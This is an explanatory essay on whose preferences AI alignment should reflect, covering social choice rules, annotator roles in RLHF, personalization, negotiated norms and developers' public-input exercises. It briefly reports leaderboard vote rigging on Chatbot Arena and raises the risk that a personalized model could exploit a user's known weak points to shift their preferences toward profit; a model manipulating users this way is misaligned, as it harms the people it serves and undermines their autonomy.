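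AI leaderboards are easier to manipulate than most elections because anyone can vote repeatedly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) ran experiments on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. That model appeared in only about 1% of contests, but the attackers didn't have to wait for it. The ratings depend on one another, so votes on other models also affected its rank.

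A strategyproof rule would not stop this kind of attack, because it prevents users from gaining by misreporting their preferences but not by casting extra votes. If the 40 users created 100 fake accounts under a random dictatorship that gave every account an equal chance of being picked, C's probability of winning would rise from 40% to 70%.

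## Whose preferences should an aligned model reflect?

The methods above combine whatever preferences a developer supplies, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories.

Whether the developer should build it depends partly on whose preferences count, since the survey left out the copyright holders. It also depends on which judgments count, because someone who would enjoy the stories may still think it wrong to produce them. Finally, it depends on how much say each person gets. Readers far outnumber copyright holders, so they would win an ordinary vote, but copyright holders with a veto could block the plan.

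Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern a person's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which also account for law, morality and other people. The comparisons developers collect for RLHF often record neither kind. An annotator who says which of two responses is less harmful is applying a standard, and may personally prefer the other response.

No choice of weights is neutral either. Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums doesn't determine the weights, but he separately defended equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being any member of society. If that person doesn't mind risk, they will want the highest average utility, while a more cautious person would care more about whoever ends up worst off.

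### The case for voting

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They expect this to produce a fairer system, better answers to questions of truth and wider public acceptance.

One proposal is to start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. No developer can ask them all, so developers could choose a sample using the methods used for citizens' assemblies. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. In practice, developers have often recruited annotators through paid-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

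How a developer recruits people can matter more than how many it recruits. Suppose 45% of stakeholders prefer response A. A random sample of 1,000 would show a majority for A less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the developer recruits from a group in which 55% prefer A, even a sample of a million will almost certainly show a false majority for A.

One objection is that social choice theory offers many rules and no agreed way to choose among them. Conitzer and colleagues themselves give an example with three alternatives in which each wins under a different rule.

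Developers who ignore social choice theory still choose a rule for combining people's preferences when they use ordinary RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues describe the way RLHF combines them as opaque or flawed. If a developer picks a rule openly, people can at least see it and argue for another.

### The case for personal models

Voting produces one result for everyone, but a language model can answer each person differently. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical average user who matches no real person well.

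How true this is depends on how people's preferences are correlated. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of directness, formality and level of detail. If the three splits are independent, a model that follows the majority on each suits only 22% of users in every respect. In the example with two opposite camps, the majority's ranking suits 60% of users perfectly and the other 40% not at all.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Apart from the cost, this is plausible for tone or length, because one user's short answers don't make another user's answers worse. The claim doesn't hold when a response affects someone other than the user.

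Gârbacea also answers several practical objections:

- **Most users already seem satisfied.** They have no personalized model to compare with, and an average can hide a dissatisfied minority.
- **Personal models cost too much.** A single graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model.
- **Preferences are unstable.** Some, such as preferred style or level of expertise, are fairly steady, and a model can treat these differently from passing moods.
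- **Nobody could audit billions of different models.** Some behavior can stay the same for everyone.

As evidence of the benefits of personalization, Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without it on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. These results provide little evidence about whether a model should adapt to someone's politics or moral views.

The risk of manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a personal model that knows which arguments and emotional appeals work on someone could use them to gradually shift that person's preferences towards whatever is profitable. Gârbacea replies that pooled models influence people too, citing research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. This suggests that pooled models aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that the risks of personal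 models are manageable.

Gârbacea therefore proposes limits. Models could freely adapt their style, tone, length and technical level. On value-laden topics, or with vulnerable people, they could adapt only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm would be the same for everyone.

Someone has to draw these lines, and Gârbacea suggests doing so through public deliberation whose results people can contest, much as legal systems set rules for people who disagree. Personalization reduces the number of questions that need a shared decision, but some of the most disputed ones remain.

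### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that models should be aligned with neither pooled nor personal preferences. People's preferences change with context and experience, and can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system built to satisfy someone's current preferences may also change those preferences in undesirable ways.

Instead, they want each AI system to follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should act as a good assistant would. That includes admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping them think through hard choices without making the choices for them, respecting their deeper values and refusing to harm others directly. An assistant must still learn its user's preferences, but the standards determine how it acts on those preferences.

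Under this proposal, the people affected would negotiate the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this more realistic than building one system to maximize everyone's preferences, which would be computationally intractable and against every developer's incentives, and could concentrate enormous power. People can also agree on a rule without sharing values. For example, a believer and an atheist might both want an assistant that doesn't try to convert them.

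The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a related view of alignment, as the fair treatment of claims, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to the people affected, who hold different beliefs about value. On such a view, a principle's popularity is not enough to justify it to the people it disadvantages.

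One worry is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems could follow norms people would hypothetically accept, and that groups could run separate systems if those systems barely affect anyone else. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system harms outsiders, but hope people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

These replies leave much of the problem unsolved. Someone, probably the developer, has to work out what people would hypothetically accept. Separate systems are a form of personalization and have the same limits. Real negotiations also need a rule for when to end. If everyone must agree, anyone who benefits from the existing arrangement can block change, and if a majority is enough, minorities can lose again. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same problem for written AI constitutions, since developers must decide who contributes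 and how to combine their contributions.

Negotiating norms still has an advantage over voting on responses. People can read a short list of principles, ask for the reasons behind each one and object to it, which is impossible with a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

### Rights and Sen's paradox

A majority can't override some rights, such as a copyright holder's veto. Many people would extend this idea to private life, letting each person decide some matters alone and the group decide the rest. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that even very limited rights of this kind can conflict with Arrow's Pareto condition, which requires that a unanimous preference prevail.

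Sen's example involves one copy of a racy novel and two people, one of them a prude. Either the prude reads it, the other person reads it, or nobody does.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other person reads it |
| The other person | The prude reads it | The other person reads it | Nobody reads it |

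If the prude may decide whether to read the book, "nobody reads it" must rank above "the prude reads it". If the other person has the same right, "the other person reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". But both people prefer the prude reading it to the other person reading it, so "the prude reads it" must rank above "the other person reads it". These three requirements form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

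In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra applied Sen's theorem to RLHF and concluded that a model aligned with everyone's values will violate some user's private ethical preferences. Mishra recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups. But Sen's theorem, like Arrow's, shows only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict. In Sen's example, both people care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves.

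The conflict disappears if the group ignores preferences about other people's private choices. Ignoring them seems reasonable when one user dislikes the crude jokes a chatbot tells another in private. But a developer can't ignore every preference about how others use a model, because objections to fraud and harassment are preferences of this kind too. The developer therefore has to separate objections to harm from mere disapproval, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

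### When may annotators be outvoted?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers need to be clear about why annotators' answers matter. Annotators can extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority. Evidence can be about facts or about a community's views, which makes four cases:

| Role | Why the answers matter | Whom to recruit | What dissent means |
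|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | They predict what the developer would decide | People likely to judge as the developer would | An error that the developer may correct |
| Evidence about facts | They help find the truth | People with relevant knowledge | A mistake, or knowledge that others lack |
| Evidence about a community's views | They show what people think | A representative sample | Part of the finding |
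| Authority | They have the standing to decide | A random or representative sample | A minority's vote |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, is a clear case of extension. As Coyne recounts, the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and screened out many applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If 30% of the test questions were matters of taste, an applicant who differed from the researchers only on those would agree with them 70% of the time and fall below the threshold. Such screening makes sense for copying the researchers' judgment, but would defeat the purpose of a study meant to learn what the public thinks.

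The same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne counts this as evidence.

Authority is the most demanding role for annotators. Coyne argues that being hired does not give an annotator authority over the public. A group of annotators might have some authority if it is randomly selected or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. It would then act as a "mini-legislature", deciding even questions that have no correct answer.

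A company can't treat annotators both as an authority that decides for the public and as an extension of its own judgment, because the public hasn't decided anything if the company removed the people who disagreed with it. Coyne warns that companies may call annotators independent while controlling their answers. The company may then seem less responsible for harm, even though it made the important decisions.

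When instructions are unclear, some annotators may apply company policy while others apply their own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators often disagree.

### A dose, a tone and a moral dispute

Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two responses gives the correct dose of a medicine, and 60 choose A. The correct dose doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the votes are evidence of which response is right. Outvoting the other 40 doesn't wrong them, since they want the correct dose too. But if those 40 are pharmacists, the developer should probably follow them. Personalization would be dangerous because it could give a wrong dose to the people who already believe that dose is right.

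Suppose the same people split over whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne thinks there is no correct answer and that the developer may choose, even against the 60, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. But the developer has little reason to overrule anyone if each user can have the tone they like.

Offensive language needs different treatment because, in Coyne's view, what counts as offensive depends on the community's standards. The developer then needs to know what percentage of people find a word offensive, not only whether a majority does.

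The hardest case is a moral dispute, such as whether a model should help someone write a speech in favor of assisted dying. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators' answers aren't evidence that any answer is correct. The developer can then apply its own view or let a representative body decide. Coyne favors a representative body for political controversies because the results affect the whole community.

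Majority rule is easier to defend if people who lose one vote can win others. Suppose a representative body decides 20 such questions, each by 60 to 40. If the questions are unrelated, each person wins 12 of them on average, and fewer than 1 in 500 people lose 15 or more. If the same two camps face each other every time, 60% of people win all 20 and the other 40% lose all 20. The vote totals are identical in both cases, but the permanent minority has a much stronger complaint. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt the authority of majorities in any case.

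A model can sometimes reflect conflicting preferences without choosing between them. Asked for a view on assisted dying, it could present several positions. Conitzer and colleagues suggest multi-winner voting rules, which choose a small set of answers that together represent what people want. Offering several answers doesn't help when the model must either carry out a request or refuse it.

A question can also combine fact and politics. Coyne, for example, would let the public decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, although the question has a factual answer. Gârbacea's limits weigh against this, because they protect factual accuracy from anyone's preferences. A possible compromise is to let the public decide when a model should volunteer its views, but require it to answer factual questions truthfully.

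### People who are affected but never asked

Even a unanimous vote among users can leave society worse off. Suppose each of 100 users values response A 0.1 more than response B, but A leaves each of 20 other people worse off by 1. The users gain 10 in total and the others lose 20. Every user's comparison favors A, so any method that relies only on those comparisons will rank A above B.

Annotators may also fail to recognize harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest selecting the people most directly affected as annotators, or even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. One might do this for fairness or because those people know more about the harm.

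Coyne makes a similar distinction between representative and diverse groups of annotators. A representative group mirrors the population and suits a poll of public opinion, while a diverse group includes people with many kinds of experience and is better for discovering harms. If a community makes up 1% of the population and five people from a representative pool judge each response, about 95% of responses will have no judge from that community.

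Some of those affected can't take part. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and animals, who might need representatives. Choosing representatives is difficult because the children or animals can't say whether they are being represented well.

### What developers do

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested a way of using public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked responses to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, with four responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of an AI model instructed to follow the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

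On average, people agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on principles such as honesty and fairness. The gaps were largest for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that everyone disagreed with the Spec occasionally or that a minority disagreed often. OpenAI also selected the prompts, required participants to read English, and relied on an AI model whose earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

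Researchers and AI systems turned the largest gaps into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. Reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion. Changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants.

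In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public views but had no authority, since OpenAI made the final decisions. The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledged that no default can satisfy everyone in some disagreements, and left those cases for future research.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting list shared about half its content with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A research model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and math tests.

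The public had more control here than in OpenAI's exercise because members of the public wrote the principles that the research model followed. But this exercise also favored statements with support across different groups, which left out the most divisive ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that it covered only one country. It appears to have had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

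OpenAI's latest Model Spec puts the individual user's intentions first. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company organized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct the applications they build on its models within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

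This is close to the bounded personalization that Gârbacea recommends. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The Spec also warns against deciding privately what someone "really" wants. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

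Such deference helps users with unusual tastes more than it helps outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which they previously couldn't, though this may make little practical difference. Much of the protection for people who never use the model therefore comes from the firm limits, which the company sets itself.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as emphasizing character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as relying more on rules of action. A model trained to have good character still reflects someone's idea of good character. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

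Publishing the new Spec doesn't guarantee that models will behave as it describes, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow it. The company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes, but it has kept the final say over any changes.
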